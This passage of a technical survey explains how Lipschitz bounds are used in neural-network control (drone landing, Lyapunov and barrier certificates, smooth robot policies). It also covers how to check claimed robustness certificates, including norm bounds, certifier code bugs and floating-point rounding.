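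This loop is stable for any k between 1 and 21. If the controller acts on the previous step's measurement instead of the current one, k has to be below 10. A steep controller also amplifies sensor noise, since a slope of 25 turns a measurement error of 0.01 into a command error of 0.25.

A neural network's slope can vary from state to state, and a bound on its Lipschitz constant limits the slope at every state. But a low constant doesn't make a controller stabilising. No controller with a constant below 1 can stabilise this machine, because its commands are too weak to cancel the 10% growth. The constant also doesn't depend on the slope's sign. The controllers u = −6x and u = 6x both have a constant of 6, but the second pushes the machine away from its target, with a growth factor of 1.7. The tightest upper bound on the growth factor that follows from the constant L alone is 1.1 + 0.1L, which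 is always above 1.

One way round this is to stabilise the system with a conventional controller and use the network only for a correction. If the conventional controller brings the factor down to 0.5, adding a learned correction with constant L raises it to at most 0.5 + 0.1L, so the loop is stable if L is below 5. Control engineers call this small-gain reasoning. The gain here is 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2, which is the most that a correction no larger than 1 can shift the state in the long run, and the loop is stable if 0.2L is below 1.

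### Learning the air forces on a landing drone

A drone close to the ground flies through air that its rotors have pushed against the floor. This ground effect increases lift and reduces drag, and a controller that ignores it has trouble landing the drone. Shi, Shi and colleagues (*Neural Lander*, 2018) trained a network to predict the force that such a controller leaves out, and added the prediction to a conventional controller.

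An expert pilot flew the drone by hand for 350 seconds, at heights from 5 centimetres to 1.5 metres. At each moment the researchers computed the aerodynamic force as the drone's mass times its acceleration, minus its weight and the thrust expected from its motors. The network learned to predict this force from 12 inputs describing the drone's height, velocity, orientation and motor commands. It had four hidden layers of ReLUs and three outputs, one for each direction in space.

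Spectral normalisation gives the network a chosen Lipschitz bound γ. The network has five weight matrices, so training divides each by its spectral norm and multiplies it by the fifth root of γ. With γ = 32, for example, each matrix has norm 2. The layers are dense, so the product of their norms is a valid global bound, apart from estimation errors from power iteration.

### A control law that depends on its own output

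The controller has to choose motor commands that produce the right total force. However, the aerodynamic force depends on how fast the motors spin, so the commands appear on both sides of the equation. Shi and colleagues solve it by repeated substitution. At each time step the controller does the following:

1. It computes the force needed to correct the drone's position and velocity.
2. It subtracts the aerodynamic force that the network predicts for the previous step's motor commands.
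3. It converts the result into a thrust, and an attitude controller supplies the torques. Multiplying these by the inverse of a matrix B gives the new motor commands. B converts squared motor speeds into thrust and torques.

The new commands change the predicted force, which changes the commands at the next step. Suppose two candidate commands differ by some distance. The network's predictions for them differ by at most L times that distance, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant, and multiplying by the inverse of B stretches this by at most the inverse's spectral norm. The update is therefore a contraction if

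‖B⁻¹‖ · L < 1.

A contraction of this kind has exactly one solution, and repeated substitution converges to it from any starting point. If the product is 0.6, each step leaves at most 60% of the error, and ten steps leave at most 0.6^10, or about 0.6%.

Suppose a single command u must satisfy u = 5 − 0.6u, whose solution is 3.125. Repeated substitution starting from 0 gives 5, 2, 3.8 and 2.72, and the tenth value is within 0.02 of the solution. The equation u = 5 − 1.2u also has a solution, 2.27, but substitution gives 5, −1, 6.2 and −2.44, which move further from it each time. A steep network could make the drone's motor commands diverge in the same way even if all its force predictions were accurate.

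In physical terms, it is enough for the predicted force to change less with the motor commands than the expected thrust does, because the network affects only the thrust. Shi and colleagues' condition is at least as strict, because it uses the norm of the whole inverse matrix, which also covers the torques.

Underestimating a spectral norm matters more in control than in image generation. If each of the five matrices exceeded its intended norm by 11%, a calculated contraction factor of 0.6 could actually be 1.01. Computing the five norms exactly after training takes very little time and rules this out.

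### What the stability theorem assumes

The contraction argument holds the drone's state fixed while the commands converge. For the moving drone, Shi and colleagues prove a separate theorem. They combine the tracking errors into one vector s, the velocity error plus a gain a times the position error. If s is zero, the position error dies away exponentially. A second gain, k, determines how strongly the controller opposes s. The theorem makes three assumptions:

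- The desired path has bounded position, velocity and acceleration.
- The motor commands change by at most ρ times the length of s from one step to the next.
- The network's prediction error is at most ε for all states and commands in a compact set, which here means a closed and bounded one.

If k is larger than Lρ, the position error then shrinks exponentially until it is at most

ε / (a · (k − Lρ)).

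The proof uses the quantity ½m‖s‖², where m is the drone's mass. The controller reduces it at a rate of at least k‖s‖². Using the previous step's commands in the prediction causes an error of at most Lρ‖s‖, and the network's prediction error adds at most ε. So ‖s‖ shrinks as long as (k − Lρ)‖s‖ is larger than ε. With ε = 0.5 newtons, k = 4, Lρ = 1 and a = 2, the drone ends up within 8.3 centimetres of its path.

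The Lipschitz bound limits the effect of using old commands, but it doesn't limit ε. A network that always predicts zero has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and satisfies every Lipschitz condition in the theorem, but its ε is the whole aerodynamic force. Shi and colleagues' baseline controller used the same control law with the predicted force set to zero, and it had trouble landing.

Deriving ε from the training flight would require a Lipschitz constant M for the true force as well as the network's constant L. If every state in the set lies within r of a recorded one, the error is at most the largest recorded error plus (L + M)r. Nobody has proved a value for M, and the force can change sharply, such as when a drone flies past the edge of a table. Covering a set in 12 dimensions closely enough would also take far more data than one flight provides. Shi and colleagues instead appeal to evidence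 that networks generalise well to new data from almost the same distribution. This makes a small ε plausible on similar flights but doesn't prove it.

The paper describes the controller as "globally exponentially stable under bounded learning errors". If the error bound holds only inside the compact set, the guarantee lasts only while the drone stays inside that set, which has to be shown separately. The second assumption is also too strict as written. A drone that follows a curved path perfectly has s = 0, so the assumption would forbid any change in its motor commands. A fixed limit c on each change would fix this and add only Lc to ε.

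### Flight results

The test drone weighed 1.47 kilograms, and a motion-capture system with 17 cameras tracked it. In the first test, it rose to one metre and then landed. The baseline controller left a height error of 13 centimetres because the ground effect held the drone up. When the controller used the learned force, the height error fell to zero and sideways drift fell by as much as 90%. A linear model of the force also reduced the height error, but not enough to land the drone.

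In the second test, the drone flew an ellipse every ten seconds, partly over a table and very close to its surface. The researchers recorded extra data near the table and trained a new network that also took the horizontal position as input. The height error fell from 15.3 to 2.7 centimetres.

Without spectral normalisation, the controller sometimes produced unexpected outputs that led to a crash. Shi and colleagues conclude that this "empirically implies the necessity" of normalisation. The crash is consistent with the contraction argument but doesn't show which condition failed, and they report neither γ nor the contraction factor. Poor predictions could have caused the crash instead, since the unnormalised network's predictions were also less smooth at descent speeds that the training flight had not covered.

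*Neural Lander*'s condition requires a small Lipschitz constant, but spectral normalisation often makes the true constant smaller than the bound, so the network can't use all of the slope the condition permits. Later work used networks with tighter bounds for similar purposes. *Bridging the Model-Reality Gap with Lipschitz Network Adaptation* (2021) adapts a robot's behaviour to match a reference model, using a network with a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1 by design. The designer can set any other constant by scaling the network's output.

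### Proving stability on a grid

A Lyapunov function supplies the information about direction that a Lipschitz constant lacks. It assigns every state a number v(x), which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every step lowers v, the state eventually reaches the target. For a mechanical system, the total energy is often a good choice of v.

Checking every state is impossible, but a Lipschitz bound makes a finite number of checks sufficient. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, place a grid over the states so that every state lies within τ of a grid point. Let L_v, L_f and L_π be Lipschitz bounds for the Lyapunov function, the machine's dynamics and the controller. The condition at each grid point is

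v(next state) < v(x) − Dτ, where D = L_v · L_f · (L_π + 1) + L_v.

The formula for D adds up how much the Lyapunov values of the current and next states can change between a grid point and a state at distance τ. The command changes by at most L_π · τ, so the state and command together change by at most (L_π + 1)τ. The next state therefore changes by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, and its Lyapunov value by at most L_v L_f(L_π + 1)τ. The Lyapunov value of the current state changes by at most L_v · τ. If the decrease in v at the grid point is larger than the sum of these two changes in Lyapunov value, v also decreases at the other state.

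With L_v = 2, L_f = 1.1 and L_π = 4, D is 13. For τ = 0.01, v has to fall by at least 0.13 at every grid point. A controller with L_π = 40 raises D to 92.2. Keeping the required fall at 0.13 would then take a grid about seven times finer in each direction, which means about 50 times as many points for two state variables and 2,500 times as many for four. A small Lipschitz bound on the controller therefore makes the proof much easier, even when a steeper controller would also be stable.

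These distances are sums of absolute values, while bounds from spectral norms are Euclidean. For a controller with one output, the Euclidean bound carries over unchanged. With p outputs, it must be multiplied by √p, so a bound of 5 becomes 10 with four outputs.

The condition can't hold very close to the target, where v is almost zero and can't fall by a fixed amount. That neighbourhood needs a separate proof, for example from a linear approximation of the machine. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume an initial controller that is known to stabilise the machine in a small set around the target.

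They also assume that the dynamics are partly unknown. A statistical model gives a range for the next state's Lyapunov value, and the check uses the upper end of that range. The model improves with each measurement. The conclusion holds with probability at least 1 − δ, provided the model's ranges are reliable and L_f is a valid bound. Their algorithm takes measurements only where it has already proved the machine safe, then updates the controller and enlarges the proved region. In simulation, it improved a neural network controller for an inverted pendulum without letting the pendulum fall.

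### Staying inside the proved region

A decrease in v at every state of a region doesn't guarantee that the machine stays in that region. Suppose v is x² + y², and a check has shown that v decreases from every state in the square where x and y lie between −1 and 1. A machine at (0.9, 0.9), where v is 1.62, could still move to (1.2, 0), where v is 1.44. This move lowers v but takes the machine outside the square, where the check proves nothing about what it does next.

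Berkenkamp and colleagues avoid this by using a level set, all the states where v is at most some number c. Each step lowers v, so a trajectory that starts in the level set never leaves it. Control engineers call such a set forward invariant. In the example, the largest level set that fits inside the square is the disc of radius 1. Every trajectory that starts in the disc converges to the target, but the proof doesn't cover the corners of the square.

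A network's regional bound needs the same argument. If L_π holds only inside the square, a proof can use it for trajectories that start in the disc, because those trajectories never leave the square.

The grid limits the method to machines with few state variables. Wei and colleagues, whose derivative bounds for Lipschitz networks were described earlier, reduce the number of checks. They train the Lyapunov function and the controller together, both as Lipschitz networks, and verify the result by branch and bound on cells of the state space. A bound on the slope alone leaves an uncertainty proportional to a cell's width. A bound on second derivatives, together with the gradient at the cell's centre, makes the uncertainty proportional to the width squared, and a bound on third derivatives makes it proportional to the width cubed. Smaller uncertainties allow larger cells. Wei and colleagues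 tested the method on six simulated systems with disturbances.

### Barrier certificates

Sometimes a machine must avoid certain states, such as a collision, but doesn't have to converge to a target. A barrier function h is negative at every forbidden state. If each step from a state with h ≥ 0 leads to another state with h ≥ 0, the set of states with h ≥ 0 is forward invariant, and a machine that starts in it never reaches a forbidden state. The machine may keep moving within the set without ever converging.

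Researchers often train a network to serve as the barrier function, and then have to verify it. Two recent works verify it using samples and Lipschitz constants. One of them, *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025), draws random states instead of using a regular grid. It divides the region into q segments and draws enough samples to certify each with confidence 1 − θ, which gives an overall confidence of at least (1 − θ)^q. With 20 segments and θ = 0.001, that is 98%. The number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The method also needs a Lipschitz constant for the machine's dynamics, and an estimate that is too low would invalidate the certificate no matter how many samples are drawn.

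When a certificate needs repair in one part of the state space, *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) trains a replacement for that part and then checks that the two certificates are compatible at the states where the machine switches between them. It computes both certificates on a grid and allows for variation between grid points of up to the Lipschitz constant times the grid distance. The boundary between the two parts has fewer dimensions than the full state space, so checking it takes fewer grid points.

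*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) instead computes bounds from the network's weights, using linear bound propagation.

### Learned policies with a built-in bound

In reinforcement learning, the network, called a policy, is usually the whole controller, with no conventional controller underneath. Policies trained in simulation often switch abruptly between extreme commands because simulated motors can produce any torque instantly. On real motors, which can't do this, such a policy may fail or wear out the machine. One remedy is to limit the policy's slope.

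Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024), in *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, built the limit into the network. Their preferred design, the Sandwich layer, computes

√2 · AᵀΨ · ReLU(√2 · Ψ⁻¹Bx + b),

where Ψ is a positive diagonal matrix and A and B, placed side by side, form a matrix whose rows have length 1 and are at right angles. The layer as a whole has a Lipschitz bound of 1, although its individual matrices may have larger norms. If A is the column (1, 1)/√2, B is the column (1, −1)/√2, Ψ is the identity and b is zero, the layer computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. Spectral normalisation would reduce this to |x|/2. The design rests on the same inequalities as LipSDP, but uses them to construct the network instead of analysing it afterwards.

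The first task was to swing a pendulum up and balance it. Without disturbances, the best strategy switches the torque sharply, and an ordinary network learned to do this, scoring −153. A Sandwich policy with a Lipschitz bound of 4 did nearly as well, scoring −157. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the ordinary policy could no longer keep the pendulum upright, but the bounded one could. The same happened when an attacker altered the measurements by up to 0.11. A bound of 3 was too strict and reduced performance even without disturbances.

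The second task was the video game Pong, in which the best possible score is 21 and a negative score means a loss. The table shows average scores and the smallest Euclidean alteration of the image, on average, that made the policy lose:

| Policy | Proved bound | Steepest slope found | Score | Smallest winning attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 738 | 20.1 | 19.5 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20 | 6.05 | −18.7 | not tested |
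| Spectral normalisation | 100 | 42.4 | 14.8 | 21.3 |
| AOL | 20 | 7.62 | −9.3 | not tested |
| AOL | 100 | 17.4 | 8.9 | 42.3 |
| Cayley | 10 | 8.99 | 17.8 | 154 |
| Sandwich | 10 | 6.90 | 19.5 | over 200 |
| Sandwich | 100 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 43.3 |

The way a network enforces its bound matters. The Sandwich policy with a bound of 10 and the spectrally normalised one with a bound of 20 had similar slopes, but the first nearly always won and the second nearly always lost. The Cayley policy came closer to its limit of 10 than the Sandwich policy did, but it scored lower and was easier to attack, so a tight bound isn't enough for good performance. Barbara and colleagues attribute the difference to the wider range of functions that Sandwich layers can represent.

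Only the second column of this table is proved. Its bound holds for every possible image, but it limits how much the network's output changes, not how many points the network loses. The attack sizes come from projected gradient descent, and a better attack might succeed with smaller alterations. The evidence that the bounded policy keeps the pendulum upright is also empirical, since it comes from simulations.

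Applying the same bound to every state can also rule out good policies. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, point out that no single constant suits all parts of the state space. For example, a car may need to brake sharply near an obstacle but steer gently elsewhere.

*LipsNet* (Song, Duan and colleagues, 2023) therefore makes the permitted slope adjustable. It extends gradient normalisation to several outputs by dividing the policy's output by the size of its Jacobian and multiplying by the desired constant. *Robust Locomotion Policy with Adaptive Lipschitz Constraint for Legged Robots* adds a second network that chooses this constant for each state, and reports smoother actions and better speed tracking on a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. The output can still jump where a ReLU switches, as in the earlier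 form of gradient normalisation, so the method doesn't guarantee a global bound.

The successor, *LipsNet++*, has no built-in bound either. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025) attribute fluctuating commands to noisy observations and a steep policy. They use a trainable filter to remove noisy frequencies from the observations, and a penalty on the Jacobian to keep the policy's slope low. They also used the policy to drive a small robot vehicle.

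### Penalising slopes at visited states

Most recent walking robots that use a Lipschitz constraint get it from a gradient penalty. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Smooth Humanoid Locomotion through Lipschitz-Constrained Policies*, introduced this method, known as LCP. They start from a true constraint, a limit K on the policy's slope over all states and actions. Finding the maximum over all states is intractable, so they replace it with an average over the states that the simulated robot visits. They then turn the constraint into a penalty, and K drops out of the formula because it is a constant. Training maximises

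reward − λ · average of ‖∇ log π(a|s)‖²,

where π(a|s) is the probability density of action a in state s, and the gradient is with respect to s.

The policy draws each action from a normal distribution around a mean that the network computes. For a fixed standard deviation σ, averaging over the draws turns the penalty into ‖J‖²/σ², where ‖J‖ is the Frobenius norm of the mean action's Jacobian. The penalty makes the mean action less steep at visited states. But if training can also adjust σ, doubling σ cuts the penalty to a quarter without making the mean action smoother.

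The penalty smoothed the robots' movements a great deal. Chen and colleagues compared it with rewards for smoothness and with a low-pass filter, which removes rapid changes from the commands. They ran each policy for ten seconds in 1,000 simulated environments. Jitter is the third derivative of the commands over time:

| Method | Action jitter | Energy use | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 42.19 | 42.68 | 28.87 |
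| Low-pass filter | 7.86 | 32.83 | 24.98 |
| Smoothness rewards | 5.74 | 25.92 | 26.56 |
| LCP, λ = 0.001 | 3.69 | 27.09 | 26.32 |
| LCP, λ = 0.002 | 3.21 | 24.57 | 26.03 |
| LCP, λ = 0.005 | 2.10 | 26.24 | 23.92 |
| LCP, λ = 0.01 | 0.17 | 5.89 | 16.11 |

With λ = 0.002, the penalty reduced jitter by a factor of 13 and the task reward by 10%. The policy in the last row was the smoothest but walked the worst. Its joints moved at about a quarter of the speed seen with λ = 0.002, because it hardly responded to anything. *Benchmarking Smoothness and Reducing High-Frequency Oscillations in Continuous Control Policies* (2024) describes the same trade-off for penalties in general. A weight that is too large makes the policy do little, and one that is too small has almost no effect on training.

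The penalty has to cover every input the policy can react to. The policy receives past observations as well as the current one. When Chen and colleagues penalised only the slope with respect to the current observation, jitter rose from 3.21 to 7.16, because the policy could still respond steeply to changes in the past observations.

They also ran the policies without further training on four real humanoids (two from Fourier, a Unitree H1 and the smaller Berkeley Humanoid). Action jitter averaged between 1.11 and 1.66 across smooth, soft and rough ground, and the robots recovered from pushes. This is good evidence that the policies work outside the simulator. But the table of hardware results includes no other smoothing method, so it doesn't show how much of the success is due to the penalty.

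### Newer hardware results

*Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Shin, Cha et al., 2025) compares spectral normalisation with the gradient penalty on a real humanoid robot, TOCABI. Spectral normalisation performed about as well and needed less memory in training because it doesn't differentiate twice. It limits the slope of the network's output at every state, but doesn't fully limit the gradient of LCP's log-probability, which also grows with the distance between the random action and the mean. The paper's bound on that gradient holds only with a probability of about 95%.

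A slope limit doesn't directly limit any physical quantity. If a policy has a constant of 4 and its observation changes by 0.5 in one step, its command can change by up to 2, which may be harmless for a leg but too much for an arm carrying a load. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits joint speed, acceleration, torque and the rate at which commands change. The limits are strict for the upper body and looser for the legs, which have to react to uneven ground. During training, a simulated run becomes more likely to end early as the robot approaches a limit, and a run that ends early earns no further rewards.

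Panchal and colleagues measured how fast the upper body's commands changed in simulation on flat ground. The rate was 4.57 radians per second with a basic penalty on abrupt commands, 1.72 with a fuller set of smoothness rewards, 1.76 with LCP and 0.65 with the new method. For the legs, LCP did worse than the smoothness rewards, at 8.75 against 5.92. On a real Unitree G1, the new method reduced the upper body's rate by a factor of 2.5 compared with smoothness rewards. The hardware comparison did not include LCP. The new method's limits are also only training targets, so the finished policy could exceed them in situations the simulation didn't include.

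*Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) uses the penalty to set how far a robot gives way when pushed, which can differ between directions. Earlier humanoid studies typically used the same limit in every direction and aimed only to reduce oscillation. *DAMP* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, uses LCP's penalty unchanged and describes it as a way to "directly enforce smooth control output", although the penalty is still an average over visited states.

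Kwak and Hwang use visited states differently. They penalise the difference between the policy's action and the action that a second output predicts from the previous state, so that states that can follow from the same previous state lead to similar actions. In an initial test on a simulated hopping robot, the penalty lowered a measure of high-frequency oscillation from 0.857 to 0.712 and raised the reward from 3,330 to 3,478. The method adds no computation after training, unlike designs that change the network's layers.

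### From a smooth policy to a proof

To prove that a learned policy stabilises a machine, one can use the policy's Lipschitz bound as L_π in the grid check. A policy built from Sandwich layers comes with a suitable bound. For a policy trained with LCP, one must first compute a bound from the trained weights, though the penalty may help to keep it small. Either route is feasible for a pendulum, which has two state variables. The Unitree H1 has 19 joints, whose positions and speeds alone make 38 variables, so a grid with only ten values for each would have 10^38 points. None of the humanoid studies offers a proof that its policy keeps the robot upright.

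## Checking a claimed bound before relying on it

A Lipschitz bound describes a mathematical function, which people use through a program that prepares the input, applies stored weights in finite precision and runs further code to compute the certificate. A mistake in any of these steps can make the claim false. For example, if a developer states that a classifier has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in Euclidean norms, an image with a margin of 1.4 is given a certified radius of 0.99.

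### Confirm the norm and the region

Every constant in the calculation has to use the same norm, and so does the radius formula. A layer that copies one number to two outputs has a constant of 1 in the maximum norm. In the Euclidean norm its constant is √2, because changing the number by 0.1 changes the output by (0.1, 0.1), which has length 0.141. Using 1 for this layer and spectral norms for the others can therefore give a product below the network's true Euclidean constant.

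If a bound holds only within a region, the certificate can't extend beyond that region. With a constant of 1 proved only within 0.5 of the image, the margin of 1.4 certifies a distance of 0.5, rather than the 0.99 it would certify if the bound held everywhere.

### Include everything before and after the network

Most image classifiers subtract an average from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation before the first layer. Subtracting doesn't affect distances, but dividing by 0.2 multiplies them, and therefore the Lipschitz constant, by 5. If the developer computed the constant of 1 for the scaled inputs, the radius of 0.99 is only 0.198 in the original pixel units. When each colour channel has its own divisor, the smallest one determines the factor. Doubling an image's height and width by repeating pixels also doubles Euclidean distances, because each pixel becomes four.

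Dividing the scores by a temperature changes the margin and the constant by the same factor, so the radius stays the same. A claimed radius is wrong if it combines a margin taken after the division with a constant computed before it. With a temperature of 0.1, the margin rises from 1.4 to 14, and using the original constant of 1 gives a radius of 9.9, ten times too large.

After training, batch normalisation multiplies each channel by a fixed number, and the largest of these numbers belongs in the product of layer constants. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues remark in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) that people rarely include it. Pooling can also add a factor. When max-pooling uses 3-by-3 windows spaced two pixels apart, the same pixel can fall in four windows. Raising that pixel can raise four outputs equally, so the layer's constant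 is √4 = 2. Delattre and colleagues' formula gives 4, which is valid but higher than necessary.

### Bound each layer's norm from above

The next step is to recompute every layer's norm from the weights in the deployed file. Those weights may differ from the ones the developer checked, for example if somebody later converted them to a lower-precision format.

Power iteration is the wrong tool for this, because it approaches the norm from below. Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues introduced, works on the whole matrix:

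1. Replace the matrix W with WᵀW. This squares every singular value.
2. Repeat this k times in all, multiplying the latest matrix by its own transpose each time. Each singular value σ has then become σ raised to the power 2^k.
3. Compute the Frobenius norm of the result, which is the square root of the sum of its squared singular values.
4. Take the 2^k-th root.

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it can't be smaller than the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. Taking the root preserves this inequality, so the result is an upper bound however early the iteration stops. The bound tightens quickly because repeated squaring makes the largest singular value much larger than the others.

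The matrix W with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has a spectral norm of 6.7082 and a Frobenius norm of 7.0711. One round of Gram iteration gives WᵀW, which has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). Its Frobenius norm is 45.28, and the square root of that is 6.7288. A second round gives 6.7083. One round of power iteration gave 6.403 or 5.000, depending on the starting vector.

The numbers would soon overflow, so the algorithm divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm in each round and multiplies the factors back in at the end. If a programmer forgets to undo the scaling, the result is no longer an upper bound.

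Delattre and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 random matrices of 2,000 by 1,000 entries:

| Method | Rounds | Average error | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power iteration | 10 | 3.3% too low | 1.1 |
| Power iteration | 100 | 0.14% too low | 10 |
| Power iteration | 1,000 | 0.0002% too low | 104 |
| Gram iteration | 10 | 0.0007% too high | 1.8 |
| Gram iteration | 11 | 0.000005% too high | 2.0 |

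A full singular value decomposition took about 1.5 seconds.

Gram iteration converges more slowly when many singular values tie for the largest, as they do in orthogonal layers, because each round then only halves the error. For a 1,000-by-1,000 orthogonal matrix, whose spectral norm is 1, ten rounds give 1.0034 and twenty give 1.000003.

The norm of the reshaped kernel isn't enough to bound the norm of a convolution. Delattre and colleagues run Gram iteration on the matrix at each frequency and take the largest result, which is a valid bound for circular padding but can be too low for zero padding. Their ResNet18 table lists a bound of 4.39 for one layer with 128 input and 128 output channels, where the zero-padding reference is 4.41, although they describe their bounds as always above the reference values. The reference comes from power iteration, so the true norm is at least 4.41. Running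 the circular calculation for a slightly larger image avoids the problem, and *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* extends Gram iteration to zero padding.

Underestimating the Lipschitz constant inflates every certified radius by the same factor. If the true constant is 1.59 times the stated one, which can happen when each of ten layers gets only one round of power iteration, a claimed radius of 0.99 should be 0.62. An attacker who moves the image by 0.8 may change the label despite the certificate.

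### Check the certifier's code

A sound method can still have a faulty implementation. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three flaws in the reference code for GloRo networks, which are classifiers with an extra "not certified" class.

One flaw was in the power iteration, which has to scale its vector to length 1 after each round. To avoid dividing by zero, the code divided by the vector's length plus 10^−9. This is harmless for ordinary weights, but in a layer with a single weight of 0.00001, the vector's length after a round is 10^−10, so the division leaves it with a length of 0.09 instead of 1. Later rounds shrink it further. The code estimated this layer's constant at 0.0000094, about 6% too low.

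Tobler and colleagues produced a worse case with an ordinary MNIST digit classifier, which they trained to 98.45% accuracy without trying to make it robust. They then repeatedly halved the weights in the second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last, which hardly changes the network's true Lipschitz constant. The GloRo code reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% on the 10,000 test images at a Euclidean radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images, so the true robust accuracy was at most 13.2%. Those images make up about 87% of the test set, which is less than the certified share, although Brau and colleagues write that the ratio of adversarial examples was greater.

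The code also handled ties incorrectly. To find the strongest rival, it removed every class whose score equalled the highest one, instead of only the winner. If all the scores were equal, no rival remained, and the code certified the input at any radius. Such an input lies on the boundary between classes, so its certified radius should be zero. Tobler and colleagues found inputs like this for all three of their image classifiers by searching for ones that made every score zero.

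The remaining flaw came from rounding. With weights around 10^−38, the code computed a Lipschitz constant of exactly 0 and certified everything.

These flaws suggest some quick tests for any certifier. Its radii should not change when one layer's weights are halved and the next layer's are doubled, provided the layers have a ReLU between them and no biases. It should not certify an input whose top scores are tied, and it should never report a Lipschitz constant of zero for a network whose output varies.

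### What a formally verified certifier proves

Tobler and colleagues also wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks code against a written specification. They proved two main properties:

- For each pair of classes, the number that the program computes from the weights is an upper bound on how fast the gap between the two scores can change.
- If the program certifies a vector of scores at a radius, no input within that radius of the original one gets a different label.

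The program computes with exact fractions, so its arithmetic introduces no rounding errors. In each round of Gram iteration, it shortens the fractions to 16 decimal places to keep them manageable and adds a bound on the resulting error. It computes the square root of x with Heron's method, which repeatedly replaces a guess r with the average of r and x/r. If the first guess is above the root, the later ones stay above it, so stopping early is safe here too. For √2, the guesses are 2, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422. The proof assumes some standard facts of linear algebra, including that the spectral norm is at most the Frobenius norm.

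The verified program certified almost as many images as the GloRo code did on the same networks. For an MNIST network with eight hidden layers of 128 units, it certified 95.74% of the test images at radius 0.3, compared with 95.76% for the GloRo code. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes, and each certificate then took about 8 milliseconds. For a CIFAR-10 network, computing the bounds took 19 hours, and certified robust accuracy at radius 0.141 was 35.95%.

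The proof covers dense ReLU networks without biases. It also assumes that the network itself computes in exact arithmetic, which no deployed network does.

### Account for rounding

Computers round after almost every operation. In the common 32-bit format, float32, each operation has a relative error of up to about 0.00000006.

Rounding in the certifier can make a certified radius slightly too large. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for adversarial examples in the narrow gap between the true radius and the computed one. They first attacked random linear classifiers, for which a simple formula gives the exact radius. When the inputs had enough entries, the attack succeeded about half the time if the size of the change to the input was measured in floating-point arithmetic, and about 5% of the time if a guaranteed upper limit on that size was used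 instead. They also tested a verifier based on mixed-integer programming on an ordinary digit-classification network. With the size of the change measured in floating-point arithmetic, the verifier wrongly verified 1,531 of the 9,671 images for which they had already found an adversarial example at the distance being checked.

Many of these violations are tiny, some in the 13th decimal place. But the error depends on the network and the input, so subtracting a small fixed amount from every radius isn't a sound remedy. Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier with very large inputs whose radius was off by about 1,000. They recommend interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for every number and rounds them outwards. Their attack on random linear classifiers never succeeded when they used it.

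Rounding in the network is a separate problem, because two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still fall on either side of a rounding step. The program therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant, even if the function it approximates does. A Lipschitz certificate usually leaves some slack, which might absorb the rounding error. Murray (2026) tested whether it does in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, using the formally verified certifier and its three float32 image classifiers. He found false certificates for all three, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search around ordinary test images found none at the usual radii.

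Murray then sabotaged the networks. In the MNIST network, he added 1,000,000 to every unit in the last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. This changes very little in exact arithmetic, but float32 numbers just below 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so rounding destroys much of the detail. The network still had 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. Murray found that 24 of those certificates were false. Similar changes to the other two networks produced 204 false certificates for Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, and 370 for CIFAR-10. This is a serious concern for a user who downloads weights from a stranger. For a network from a trusted source, rounding at this precision is a much smaller worry than a wrong constant.

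Murray's remedy is to require a larger margin. For each rival class, the margin has to exceed

L · ε + E₁ + E₂,

where L is the constant for that pair of classes and ε is the radius. E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the image itself, and E₂ bounds it at every input within the radius. The resulting certifier rejected every certificate that he had refuted. It lowered certified robust accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10. He proved the method with a proof assistant, but the Python program that implements it is unverified.

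### Low-precision networks

Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with relative errors of up to about 0.4% per operation. Brau and colleagues warn that whether the Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

Anyone with the finished weights can easily check part of a claimed bound by computing the weight matrices' norms in 64-bit arithmetic. A LipNeXt with 32 blocks multiplies by 64 matrices in those blocks. If rounding had raised each matrix's norm by 0.2%, the network's bound would be 1.14 instead of 1, and a claimed radius of 1 would be 0.88.

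Rounding errors made while the network runs are harder to bound. Murray's method is useful only if a layer's width times the relative error per operation is well below 1. For the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt, which has 5,792 channels, that product would be about 23 if the hardware also added in bfloat16. Graphics processors usually add in 32 bits, which makes the error much smaller, but storing each result in 16 bits rounds it again. Running the finished network in float32 would be slower but would make the certificates easier to trust. It is still an open question whether anyone can prove useful certificates for a billion-parameter network that runs in bfloat16.

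### Search for a violation

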